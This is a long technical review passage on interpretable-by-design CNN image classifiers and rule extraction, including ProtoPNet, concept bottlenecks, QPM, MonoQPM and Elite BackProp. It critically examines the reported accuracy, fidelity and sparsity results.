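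The Feature-Align CNN, from Farvardin and Chapman's *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026), ties feature maps to classes by the maps' position in the network, using a changed architecture and no extra loss. For a task with 100 classes, the last layer has 600 maps, assigned in order, six to each class. A class's score is the average of the values in its six maps, and the network divides each score by the sum of all the scores. The network has no dense layers to mix the evidence, so it avoids the step that caused Odense and d'Avila Garcez the most trouble.

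The layers before that also keep their maps in order. Layer L computes

new map = ReLU[ (1 − 1/L) × old map + (1/L) × tanh(change) ]

where "change" is the output of the layer's convolutions, tanh limits it to between −1 and 1, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In layer 10, for example, nine tenths of each map comes from the same map in layer 9. A map can therefore change only gradually, and one can follow it through all 24 layers. For a photograph of a stork, the stork maps were active on the grass in the early layers and on the head and upper leg in the later ones.

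Farvardin and Chapman prove that the average of a class's final maps is identical to its heatmap from Grad-CAM, a standard post-hoc method, so the explanation requires no extra computation. On 100 ImageNet classes, their network reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the same network with ordinary skip connections and a dense final layer, and 83.4% for a ResNet-18 with a better training procedure. They also removed pixels in order of importance and measured the change in accuracy. On this test, slower methods that repeatedly cover parts of the image did better until about a fifth of the pixels were gone.

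They do not measure whether individual kernels have a consistent meaning beyond their class. The proof concerns the average of the six stork maps, which would be the same however the evidence was divided among them. One map might respond to the head and another to the leg, or all six might respond to both. Someone who wanted rules about storks would still have to examine each map to find out what it responds to.

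## Building interpretable components into the architecture

Some architectures go further than the Feature-Align CNN by adding a layer of units meant to be understandable to people and computing the class from those units alone. A unit can compare the input with part of a training image, or it can represent a concept that people have labelled or a feature that several classes share.

### Classifying a bird by comparison

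The best-known of these designs is ProtoPNet, which Townsend and colleagues cited for explanations such as "wing and beak, therefore bird". Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained it to recognise 200 bird species from species labels alone, with no labels for heads or wings. (This is not the Chen of concept whitening, although Rudin worked on both.)

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG16 and adds two layers of 1×1 kernels. The output is a grid of 7×7 cells, each a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The network also learns 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, which are vectors of the same length. For each prototype and each cell, it calculates the squared distance d² between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity:

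similarity = log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite. If ε is 0.0001, identical vectors have a similarity of 9.2, vectors with d² = 0.01 have 4.6, and vectors with d² = 1 have 0.7. Each prototype gets a 7×7 map of these similarities. The highest value in each map goes to a final linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of these maximum values for each species.

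The first of three training stages adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The final layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. Besides the usual classification loss, one penalty pulls part of each image towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes all its parts away from the prototypes of other species.

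The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from the training images of its species. Each prototype then corresponds to a patch of a training photograph that the network can show to the user. Projection could change the classifications, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct classification stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the top species leads by enough. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of about 14 to 16 points, so the guarantee covers only confident classifications.

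The third stage trains only the final layer. A penalty pushes its negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "not a gull, therefore a sparrow".

In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype and 4.392 to a wing prototype. We can complete the example with an invented belly prototype and an invented rival species, and set the weights to 1 within a species and 0 otherwise:

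| Prototype | Red-bellied woodpecker | Rival species (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 2.5 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 2.0 |
| Belly (invented) | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Total | 13.991 | 5.9 |

With only these two species, the softmax gives the woodpecker a probability of 99.97%. The explanation is faithful from the similarities onward because it is the calculation the network performs. How the convolutional layers produced the similarities remains as opaque as in any CNN.

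Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the six ordinary networks they had built it on, using photographs cropped to the bird:

| Base network | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The prototypes raised accuracy for the two older networks and lowered it by up to 3.5 points for the others. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the user then has to consider 6,000 prototypes, and the table doesn't include three ordinary networks combined for comparison. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) found a much larger loss in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*. In their own set-up with ResNet-34, ProtoPNet reached 66.4% and the ordinary network 79.1%.

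### Similar to the network, different to a person

ProtoPNet marks the matching area with a box around the most active 5% of pixels. If these pixels form one compact patch, the box is about 50 pixels wide. But each cell in VGG16's 7×7 grid depends on an area of up to 212×212 pixels, nearly the whole image. A match that appears to be based on the head could therefore depend partly on pixels outside the box.

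The explanation also assumes that patches have similar vectors exactly when they look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found patches that have similar vectors but look different, and patches that look similar but have different vectors.

In their first experiment, the researchers started with a photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They altered each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, so that the prototype would match the bird's stomach instead. The network still classified the species correctly, but its explanation now compared the bird's stomach with a head. The researchers then tried to move the match for each of the five best-matching prototypes on 200 correctly classified photographs. They succeeded with at least one of the five on 99.5% of the photographs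 for ResNet-18 and 93% for ResNet-34. Requiring only one success in five is lenient, and pixel changes like these don't occur by accident.

Their second experiment is more worrying in practice. They applied heavy JPEG compression, which people barely notice, to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 then classified 82% of test images correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 46% when none were. The network had learned to use traces of compression to identify species, while its explanations still showed matching bird parts. A similar problem could arise in a hospital if scans of healthy and sick patients came from different machines.

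Hoffmann and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. Training on deliberately altered images cut the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell by about 20 points, to 56% for ResNet-18 and 59% for ResNet-34. For the second problem, they compressed a random half of all training images. This brought ResNet-34 back to 77.7% on uncompressed images, only two points below a ProtoPNet trained without any compression. However, the second remedy requires someone to have noticed the misleading clue.

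Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked the link between a prototype and its picture in ProtoViT, a version of the design that uses a vision transformer instead of a CNN. In the projection stage, they replaced the model's bird prototypes with the closest vectors from photographs of cars. The model still classified birds with 85% accuracy, but its explanations were based on each bird's resemblance to parts of cars.

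This works because the final layer needs only prototype vectors whose positions are useful for classification, whatever pictures they come from. Projection ensures that each vector comes from the picture shown with it, but not that a person can see in the picture what the vector represents. This mismatch is obvious with car prototypes but easy to miss with bird prototypes, because a person who sees two heads side by side will assume that the network compared them as heads.

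Later designs fix some of these problems. PIP-Net trains on pairs of differently altered versions of the same image and rewards the network for finding the same prototypes in both. If the alterations include compression, for example, the prototypes should depend on it less. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead adds a post-hoc explanation of the prototypes in a trained ProtoPNet.

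PIP-Net can also be manipulated. Baniecki and Biecek trained one to classify skin lesions and planted a hidden trigger that changed its prediction from benign to malignant. They could also keep the trigger from showing up in the explanation. The attack requires access to the training process, so it matters mostly to people who use a model they did not train.

### Predicting named concepts first

Concept bottleneck models start from names instead of pictures. The training images need labels for concepts as well as classes. The bird photographs used for ProtoPNet, for instance, come with 312 labelled attributes. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe the calculation in two steps:

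concept scores = σ(activations × W₁ + b₁)

class probabilities = softmax(concept scores × W₂ + b₂)

Here σ converts each score to a value between 0 and 1, and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are learned weights and constants. The second step uses only the concept scores, so a user who sees a high score for "red breast" on a bird with no red on it can change the score to 0 and check whether the predicted species changes. ProtoPNet has no equally natural way to correct this kind of error.

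Labelling the concepts in each training image takes a lot of work, so newer versions get their concepts from a language model, an existing concept set or a sparse autoencoder. They can cover more classes, but without concept labels for each image, the concept names need the same testing as kernel names.

Even with good labels, a concept's score can leak information about the class that is unrelated to the concept. Suppose two species both have striped wings, and "striped wing" is the only concept. The model should be unable to tell them apart, but it can learn to give the first species a score of 0.95 and the second a score of 0.75. Both scores are above 0.5, so both correctly indicate stripes, and the final layer can separate the species at 0.85. The explanation mentions only stripes, although the difference between the scores might come from the beaks.

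Training often encourages this because the usual loss adds λ times the concept loss to the classification loss, which falls when the scores separate the species. Raising λ pushes both scores closer to 1, but the final layer can compensate with larger weights. If its weights are ten times as large, a gap of 0.02 between the scores has the same effect as a gap of 0.2 had with the original weights.

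One test for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the final layer. In the example, both species would then have a score of 1, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean leakage, since a score of 0.6 may reflect a half-hidden wing. The test can also miss leakage, because a model with 312 concepts could get a few irrelevant ones wrong in a pattern that identifies the species. Checking each concept's accuracy separately for each species should reveal such a pattern.

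A defender of concept bottlenecks can reply that leakage comes from the training method rather than the bottleneck itself. If the final layer learns from human concept labels instead of predicted scores, it never learns to use small differences in the scores. The model then loses accuracy whenever the list of concepts is too short to separate the classes, but the user can at least see from this loss that concepts are missing, which leakage would hide.

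### Layers with steps

Binarisation leaves each kernel with two possible values, whereas Bologna and Fossati (2020) allow up to 100 values in *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*. They insert a staircase function between the convolutional and dense layers of a trained CNN. The function rounds each number down to the nearest of 50 or 100 steps between −5 and 5. With 100 steps, 0.37 becomes 0.3.

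The network's answer can then change only where one of these numbers crosses the edge of a step. Conditions such as "input 40 is at least 0.3" can therefore, in principle, describe the dense layers exactly. The algorithm builds a decision tree that agrees with the network on all the training images, turns the tree's paths into rules, and removes unnecessary conditions and rules.

Townsend and colleagues count Bologna and Fossati's network as partly interpretable by design because some layers have discrete values. But the staircase activation function hardly changes the trained network, and accuracy on handwritten digits only fell from 99.39% to 99.36%. The second convolutional layer is a clearer example of design for interpretability. Bologna and Fossati connected each kernel there to only one feature map so that extracting rules takes less computation.

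| Task | Network with staircase | Rules | Fidelity | Number of rules | Antecedents per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 97.8% | 98.3% | 1,570 | 11.6 |
| Skin lesions, 28×28 grey images | 81.8% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 222 | 6.9 |
| Skin lesions, outputs of a pretrained VGG | 83.8% | 83.1% | 95.0% | 199 | 5.7 |

Fidelity is high on the ten digit classes, although classifying digits is an easy task. In the digit network, each antecedent refers to one position in one feature map and can use any of the steps as its threshold, so the rules keep much of the information that an activation norm and a single threshold discard. The drawback is that the rule set for digits has about 18,000 antecedents.

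Bologna and Fossati also measure accuracy leniently. When several rules apply to the same image and give different classes, they count the classification as correct if the network's own answer is among those classes, even though a person with only the rules would not know which one to choose.

A condition on one position in a feature map means little to a reader, so a second step translates each rule into rules about pixels. This step treats "the rule applies" and "the rule doesn't apply" as two classes, applies a staircase function to the input image and extracts rules from the convolutional layers. In the six cases that Bologna and Fossati describe, one rule from the dense layers became between 63 and 218 pixel rules. If each of the 1,570 digit rules became 100 pixel rules, there would be 157,000 in total. Many of the pixel rules for skin lesions covered only three or four training images.

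Only the dense-layer rules make predictions. Townsend and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of using individual units as antecedents. The pixel rules serve as explanations, and Bologna and Fossati do not report accuracy or fidelity for them.

Extracted rules can still be useful to doctors, who would want to know if a network judges skin lesions by the corner of the photograph. One rule for "benign" depended on whether pixels in the top left corner were dark. Bologna and Fossati checked the training images and found that many benign ones had grey or dark corners, which they suspect comes from how the photographs were taken. A later version by Boutay and Bologna (2025) uses image patches instead of pixels, and a second model assigns a probability to each patch.

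### Five features for each class

With thousands of rules or prototypes, a person can check individual decisions but can hardly understand the model as a whole. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the number of features a person has to examine. For the 200 bird species, its Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model keeps 50 of ResNet-50's 2,048 final feature maps and assigns exactly five to each species. All weights are 0 or 1, so a species' score is the sum of the averages of its five maps.

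The method first trains an ordinary network with a loss that encourages its features to respond in different places. An optimisation program then chooses the features and their assignment to classes together. It looks for the highest value of

correlation between classes and their features − similarity between the chosen features + preference for localised features

No two classes may be assigned the same five features, since the model couldn't tell the classes apart. Finally, the network continues training with the assignment fixed, and the features adapt to it.

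Each feature serves an average of 20 species (200 × 5 / 50). Norrenbrock and colleagues want this sharing because a feature that belongs to a single class can become a detector for that class. They criticise PIP-Net for this reason.

Having only five features per class also makes classes easy to compare. In one example, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ in one, which responds to the head. The four shared features add the same amount to both scores, so only the two head features decide between the breeds. This explanation is exact and much shorter than one that compares 2,048 weights for each breed.

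It is still a sum rather than a rule, so a strong response from one feature can make up for a weak one from another, whereas "A ∧ B" requires both. The features also have no names, although naming 50 is far less work than naming 2,048.

Norrenbrock and colleagues describe QPM as the most accurate model of this compact kind, but it still performs worse than ordinary networks. The geometric mean probability assigned to the correct class falls from 59% for the original ResNet-50 to 50% for QPM on birds, and from 38% to 26% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. These figures follow from the losses that *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports for the two models. Some of the difference may be lower confidence rather than more mistakes. The same pipeline also works with other sources of features, and *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies it to a large pretrained vision model.

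### Splitting the shared features

If 20 species share one feature, the easiest way for it to help identify them all may be to respond to two unrelated things. On ImageNet, around 100 classes can share a feature, and nobody could name one thing they all have in common.

*MonoQPM* splits such features after training. It divides the classes that use a feature, whereas DUNE divides a unit's weights. For each feature, the method takes the correctly classified training images of those classes and records what share of each earlier feature map is active. It reduces these shares to one number per image and then clusters the numbers, using a statistical criterion that penalises extra clusters to choose how many there are. Each cluster is treated as a separate concept.

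Each class then belongs to every concept that accounts for a minimum share of its images, which is 25% when there are two concepts. One feature in the bird model had a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows. Of the images of the parakeet auklet, a small seabird, 66% fell into the first concept and 34% into the second, so the auklet belongs to both.

When the model classifies an image, it normally counts only one of the feature's concepts as present and removes the feature's contribution from classes that don't have that concept. Suppose the feature contributes 4 points each to a gull and a sparrow, and the other features give the gull 10 and the sparrow 3. The original model scores them 14 and 7. MonoQPM picks the seabird concept because the gull has the highest score among the classes that use the feature. The sparrow therefore loses the 4 points, and the scores become 14 and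 3.

The leading class always keeps its full score, so the top prediction and the accuracy stay the same. But this means the model selects the concept based on which class has the highest score. If it misclassifies a sparrow as a gull, the explanation will list the seabird concept as present, whatever the photograph shows. The concepts are therefore better evidence of what a feature can respond to than of what it responded to in a particular image.

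ResNet-50 features averaged 2.6 concepts each on birds, 2.4 on cars and 4.9 on ImageNet. For birds, this turns 50 features into about 129 concepts that need names. As a test, the researchers trained models on birds and cars together. Many features served both, but after the researchers split the features into concepts, no concept included both birds and cars. This result is convincing for very different classes, though separating two kinds of bird is harder.

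Most of the evidence for MonoQPM concerns prediction sets, which are lists of classes that contain the correct class with a guaranteed frequency. If a feature wrongly raises the scores of unrelated classes, the list gets longer. On ImageNet, with the guarantee set at 88%, MonoQPM's lists were 66% as long as QPM's. On bird images, however, a simple method that splits each feature's classes into two groups by overall similarity did almost as well on the main measure of list length. It did worse on a second measure and slightly lowered the quality of the probabilities. So shorter lists show that a split removes interference between classes, but not that each resulting concept has one meaning.

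### Do ordinary CNNs already qualify?

Boubekki and Clemmensen argue that many CNNs have the structure of a self-explaining model without any redesign. ResNets and many other CNNs average each feature map and pass the averages to one linear layer. Averaging first and applying the weights afterwards gives the same result as applying the weights at each position and then averaging:

(1/R × Σ hᵣ) · c = 1/R × Σ (hᵣ · c)

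Here hᵣ contains all the kernels' values at position r, R is the number of positions and c contains the weights for one class. If four positions score 9, 1, 0 and 2 for "woodpecker", the class score is the average, 3, and three quarters of it comes from the first position. One can read c as a prototype and hᵣ · c as the similarity between the prototype and that part of the image, much as in ProtoPNet.

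The identity is exact and provides a map of the evidence without extra work. It doesn't apply to VGG16, which sends every position separately into three dense layers. More importantly, it doesn't establish what c stands for. Ji and colleagues define self-interpretable networks partly by constraints that make their components understandable, and ordinary training doesn't impose them.

Boubekki and Clemmensen's own measurements show that these prototypes are poor. The cosine similarity between a bird species' weights and its images is about 0.51, an angle of 59 degrees. The weights mark which side of a boundary the species lies on, not what it typically looks like. Each class also has only one such prototype, which cannot represent heads and wings separately.

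To remedy this, they keep the convolutional layers and replace the linear layer with the centres of clusters of training images. With one cluster per species, the similarity rises to 0.93. A classifier with five clusters per species is 78.6% accurate, compared with 79.1% for the CNN. To explain parts of an image, another version matches each position to the nearest cluster centre and picks the class with the most positions, with 75.2% accuracy. Adding information from earlier layers gives more detailed maps but reduces accuracy to 52.8%.

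These are new classifiers, so they can disagree with the CNN, unlike the reinterpretation of the linear layer. Boubekki and Clemmensen report the classifiers' accuracy but not their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the CNN. The accuracies show only that the version that matches positions agrees with the CNN on somewhere between 54% and 96% of the bird photographs.

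## Extracting rules from networks trained for meaningful or sparse kernels

Special training can give kernels clearer meanings, but the dense layers still combine them in ways nobody can read. Extracted rules are readable but need kernels with clear meanings, so it makes sense to use both methods together. Townsend and colleagues conjectured that ERIC would work on specially trained networks, though not yet on specially designed ones. They left testing this to future work, along with the question of how such training would affect fidelity.

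According to Research Outreach's *Understanding neural networks with neural-symbolic integration* (2021), which the team approved, some of ERIC's kernels were hard to name, and some pairs looked identical to the human eye. This led the team to develop Elite BackProp, a training method that simplifies extraction. Another group had already built trees on kernels trained to represent object parts.

### A tree of weighted sums

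Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, wanted to know how much each part of an animal adds to a network's score for a class. They started from the interpretable CNN, whose training pushes each kernel in the top layers to respond to one part.

The dense layers make this hard to see because they set negative values to zero, and different images produce negative values in different places. For any one image, however, the pattern is fixed, so the dense layers reduce to a single weighted sum:

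score = Σ g × x + b

Here x is a number in a feature map, g is its weight for this image, and b is a constant. The sum is exact. A kernel trained to detect an object part should have only one peak per image, so Zhang and colleagues then simplify the sum by using one average response and one average weight for each kernel. This gives each kernel's approximate contribution.

The tree summarises these lists for one class. If the class is birds, it starts with one leaf for each training image of a bird. The algorithm repeatedly merges groups of images with similar weights, finding a common set of weights for each new group and dropping the kernels that matter little. One final group might contain standing birds, where head kernels count most, and another flying birds, where wing kernels do. Merging stops when the loss in the tree's ability to tell birds from other images would outweigh the gain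 in simplicity.

Each node in this tree is a weighted sum, whereas ERIC's trees use true-or-false tests. The sums avoid the losses of binarisation but give the reader percentages instead of rules. In one example, a head kernel contributes 2.32% and a feet kernel 0.72%. The CNN still classifies the images, and Zhang and Zhu state that the tree is not designed for classification. To explain a new image, one calculates its weights and moves down the tree, choosing the node with the most similar weights at each level.

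To test a node, Zhang and colleagues used a version of IoU to compare the contributions it assigns to kernels with the kernels' real contributions. If two kernels really contribute 6 and 2, and the node gives them 2 and 2, the overlap is (2 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. They also classified images using the nodes' sums. The table shows averages for VGG16 on the six Pascal animals, with a separate network for each animal. The networks themselves were 95.4% accurate.

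| Level of the tree | Number of nodes | Overlap with real contributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 3.8 | 0.22 | 94.2% |
| 10th | 59 | 0.36 | 90.1% |
| 100th | 362 | 0.67 | 89.4% |
| Leaves | one per training image | 1.00 | 88.2% |

A person could study four nodes per animal, but the contributions at that level are mostly wrong. They are perfect at the bottom only because each leaf holds the weights of a single training image, so it doesn't summarise anything. Three smaller networks did better at the second level, with overlaps between 0.33 and 0.47.

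Accuracy is highest at the level where the overlap is lowest, so anyone who judged these explanations by accuracy would choose the level that describes the network worst. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method builds the tree from what images of the animal have in common and uses no other images, so finer nodes are no better at distinguishing the animal from everything else.

The results look better when the contributions are added up by body part. For birds, the second-level nodes' estimates of a part's contribution were off by an average of only 1.3% of the score. But the published formula averages signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The part names are also rough, because the researchers assigned every kernel in the bird network to the breast, forehead, nape or tail, whichever landmark was nearest. A beak kernel would presumably count as "forehead". They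 built trees only for part-trained networks, so we don't know how much the part training helped.

### Rules from prototypes

In *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, Parise and Mac Namee (2025) extracted rules from ProtoPNet, a specially designed architecture. They trained it on ten bird species and gave each prototype an atom that is true if the prototype is present in the image. They then used an adapted version of the rule learner RIPPER to produce rules. One of these classifies a bird as a black-billed cuckoo if prototypes 77 and 78 are present and prototype 22 is absent.

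The 71 rules had 2.42 conditions on average and agreed with ProtoPNet on 70% of the test images. ProtoPNet was 85% accurate and the rules 72%. So extraction can be adapted to a designed architecture, though with a considerable loss of accuracy and fidelity. The rules give an overview of the whole model, but they are less faithful than ProtoPNet's own explanations of single decisions, which are exact from the similarities onward.

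The experiment was very small, with about 196 training images for RIPPER, fewer than three per rule, and about 84 test images. The atoms may also be unreliable, because the method adds random noise to each prototype's score before applying the threshold. Under the published formulas, a prototype with a score of 0 counts as present 63% of the time. If the noise was still added during extraction, some of the disagreement could be due to chance.

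### How Elite BackProp chooses kernels

Like the interpretable CNN, Elite BackProp keeps the ordinary architecture and adds a penalty during training. Its penalty limits how many kernels respond strongly to each class and doesn't involve parts. Each class has a few kernels that may respond to it freely, which Kasioumis and colleagues call its elite.

The method keeps a running total for every combination of kernel and class. Each time the network processes a training photograph of a street, for example, the method adds the average value of each feature map to that kernel's total for streets. It then ranks the kernels by their totals. The top K kernels are the elite and have a penalty weight of 0. Every other kernel gets

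weight = kernel's total / total of the kernel ranked K

To get the penalty for an image, the method multiplies each kernel's average response by its weight for the image's class and adds up the results. The full loss is

Loss = CE + λ × penalty

where CE is the cross-entropy and λ controls how much the penalty matters. Suppose K is 2 and there are four kernels:

| Kernel | Total for streets | Weight | Response to a new street | Penalty |
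|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| D | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Kernel C just missed the elite and gets by far the largest penalty. Training therefore opens a gap between the elite kernels and those ranked just below them, while barely penalizing kernels like D, which hardly respond to streets.

The paper describes 1 minus a kernel's weight as the probability that the kernel is active for the class. This is confusing, because it gives C a probability of 25% and the much less active D 75%. It's easier to think of the weights as penalties. Padalkar and colleagues describe the elite kernels as reinforced, but the loss only exempts them from the penalty. They become stronger because the network still has to classify streets, and it can use A and B without penalty.

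A kernel can belong to the elite of several classes. Kasioumis and colleagues want this because trees appear in all their road scenes, and one shared tree kernel is more useful than a separate one for each class.

Training could lower the penalty just by shrinking all the responses and enlarging the weights in the next layer. Kasioumis and colleagues recommend limiting those weights, although doing so made no significant difference in their early experiments. This rescaling wouldn't change the atoms, because halving all of a kernel's responses also halves its threshold.

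Kernels that respond to few images should lose less information when binarised. Suppose a kernel has a norm of 10 on 10 of 100 images and 0 on the rest. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the threshold is 1 in ERIC, 4 in the decision trees of Kasioumis and colleagues, and 2.7 in NeSyFOLD. All three thresholds give the same atom, which keeps all the information in the norm. Real kernels don't fit this pattern exactly, but the closer they come to it, the less the choice of threshold matters.

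### Fidelity and sparsity in two experiments

Kasioumis and colleagues tested the method on VGG16, applying the penalty to the last convolutional layer. One task was to tell forest roads, highways and streets apart, and the other was to tell the six Pascal animals apart. They fitted decision trees to each network's outputs and averaged the results over three runs. They set K = 25 for both tasks, which allows at most 75 of the 512 kernels to be elite for the roads and 150 for the animals.

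They compared Elite BackProp with four methods that limit activity without regard to class:

- k-WTA keeps only the strongest responses in a layer and sets the rest to zero.
- Duty Cycle does the same, but favours units that have not been active recently.
- EASR penalises units whose average response differs from a low target.
- Sparseout combines a penalty on responses with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

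The table gives the Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 if all values are equal and 1 if only one of them is above zero. "Atoms" is the number of different kernels in the rules.

| Training | Sparsity, roads | Fidelity, roads | Atoms, roads | Sparsity, animals | Fidelity, animals | Atoms, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 82.35% | 44 | 0.45 | 57.68% | 54 |
| Elite BackProp | 0.93 | 89.87% | 12 | 0.86 | 72.69% | 26 |
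| k-WTA | 0.64 | 86.46% | 31 | 0.48 | 71.19% | 48 |
| Duty Cycle | 0.74 | 87.11% | 28 | 0.62 | 67.33% | 44 |
| EASR | 0.93 | 84.38% | 19 | 0.73 | 59.25% | 42 |
| Sparseout | 0.63 | 84.84% | 36 | 0.49 | 68.26% | 39 |

On the roads, Elite BackProp raised fidelity by more than seven points and cut the number of kernels to name from 44 to 12. The network's accuracy also rose, from 87.5% to 89.5%. All four rival methods improved its accuracy too, so this benefit may come from sparsity in general.

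The improvement on the animals was even larger, at 15 points, but the rules still gave a different class from the network on 27% of the images, which is too many for anyone who needs to explain individual decisions.

The rules did not shrink as much as the number of atoms. For the roads, there were 36 rules instead of 56, but the average tree depth stayed at 6, so a single rule could still have six conditions. The rules reuse the same 12 kernels, which reduces the work of naming kernels more than the work of reading rules. Kasioumis and colleagues illustrate the method with rules from trees of depth 3, which are much easier to read than the rules behind the results in the table.

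Overall sparsity is a poor guide to fidelity. On the roads, EASR made the network as sparse as Elite BackProp did, but its rules were more than five points less faithful. On the animals, k-WTA barely increased sparsity, yet its rules came within two points of Elite BackProp's fidelity and its network was more accurate (91.9% compared with 89.2%). Elite BackProp's clearest advantage is that its rules need fewer atoms, probably because it is the only one of these methods that assigns a small group of kernels to each class. With larger values of K, however, its rules used more atoms and were less faithful, and its results became similar to those of the other methods.

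One row of the table contains an error or mixes different sets of images. The Duty Cycle network was 87.5% accurate on the animals and its rules were 53.5% accurate, so the two must disagree on at least 34% of the images, and fidelity can be at most 66%. The reported value is 67.33%.

### Shorter rules for NeSyFOLD

Padalkar and colleagues took the networks from their NeSyFOLD experiments, trained each with Elite BackProp for 50 more passes through the data, and extracted the rules again. They set K to 20 for the ten-room and traffic-sign datasets and to 5 for the others.

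| Classes | Size before | Size after | Atoms before | Atoms after | Rule accuracy before | Rule accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 28 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 92% | 92% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 49 | 16 | 28 | 10 | 84% | 86% |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 26 | 7 | 16 | 6 | 92% | 91% |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 60 | 23 | 32 | 9 | 79% | 78% |
| Five types of room | 131 | 30 | 56 | 12 | 64% | 67% |
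| Ten types of room | 131 | 65 | 84 | 36 | 42% | 44% |
| 43 traffic signs | 418 | 99 | 206 | 58 | 75% | 85% |
| Average | 120 | 36 | 63 | 20 | 75% | 78% |

The rule sets became at least 50% smaller on every data set. The number of atoms fell by about two thirds on average, so there are also far fewer atoms to name. NeSyFOLD's better rule learner had hardly reduced the number of atoms compared with ERIC, so this reduction comes from changing the network.

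The gain in accuracy is less certain. Two thirds of it comes from the traffic signs, where results after retraining had a standard deviation of 13 points over five runs. On the other six data sets, accuracy changed by between −1 and 3 points. Fidelity changed in almost the same way, and its average rose from 78% to 80%. Sparse training therefore did little for the hardest scenes, and with ten types of room the rules still agreed with the network on only 49% of images.

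In an earlier version of the paper, Padalkar and colleagues found the same thing for eight more combinations of three road scenes. The average size fell from 55 to 20, accuracy changed by between −1 and 2 points, and fidelity never fell. The reduction in size is therefore well established for small scene problems.

Neither version includes a comparison network given 50 more passes of ordinary training, and neither gives the accuracy of the retrained CNNs. Extra training alone is unlikely to have shortened the rules this much, but it could explain small gains in accuracy.

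The rule sets in the appendix of the earlier version show what the numbers mean for a reader. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the ordinary network's rules used 18 kernels, and the labelling algorithm named 15 of them "building". One rule assigned "desert road" if building7 was active. After retraining, the complete rule set was:

1. street if building1
2. forest road if trees1
3. desert road if sky2
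4. forest road if tree1
5. desert road if sky1 and not building2
6. street if building2

Anyone can read this ordered list in a few seconds, and most of it sounds sensible.

### Fewer kernels, or clearer ones?

A short list of familiar words can still be misleading. Streets and forest roads also have sky above them, so detecting sky alone would be a strange way to recognise deserts. Perhaps sky2 responds to wide, open skies, or to desert landscapes in general, and was named for sky because sky fills most of its active region. If it responds to desert landscapes, the third rule would mean little more than that a scene is a desert road if it looks like a desert.

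Elite BackProp does not prevent this. Its penalty depends only on how strongly a kernel responds to each class, not on where in the image it responds or what it responds to. A kernel that responded to both traffic signs and shop windows could be in the elite for streets without being penalized. Allowing only five kernels per class might even encourage such mixtures, since the network has to fit all the features it uses to recognize a street into fewer kernels. High sparsity and short rules are therefore not evidence that the kernels have clear meanings.

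Kasioumis and colleagues use pictures to support their claim of clearer meanings. One kernel responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the training and only to trees afterwards. Another responded to traffic signs and trees before, and only to traffic signs afterwards. These examples are encouraging but hand-picked, and they don't report how many kernels improved. Measuring all the kernels before and after training, with a method like Network Dissection, would have been far more informative.

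The best evidence comes from Padalkar and colleagues' adherence test, which checks whether active kernels match their names. Kernels trained with Elite BackProp passed more often on average, even though their names contained fewer concepts at every margin setting. The improvement is real, but it was measured in only one run on each of three data sets, and the test doesn't cover negated antecedents such as "not building2".

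Padalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the names also make less sense as the number of classes grows. In the retrained network's rules for five types of room, an active cabinet kernel suggests a dining room and an active chair kernel suggests a kitchen. The ordinary network's rules have the same odd pattern, so somebody may have swapped the two class names when writing out the rules. Measuring accuracy, fidelity and size would not have revealed the problem, because none of them depends on the names.

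Zhang and colleagues' trees have the opposite problem. The separate tests of the interpretable CNN give fairly good evidence that its kernels match parts, at least for VGG16 on animals, but the trees' most readable nodes describe the kernels' contributions badly. None of these experiments combines kernels trained to match parts with ERIC's or NeSyFOLD's rules, so the conjecture remains largely untested for meaningful kernels, as opposed to sparse ones.

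### The rules describe the retrained network

Elite BackProp retrains the network before rule extraction. The rules' fidelity of 89.87% on the roads therefore measures how often they agree with the retrained network, not with the original one.

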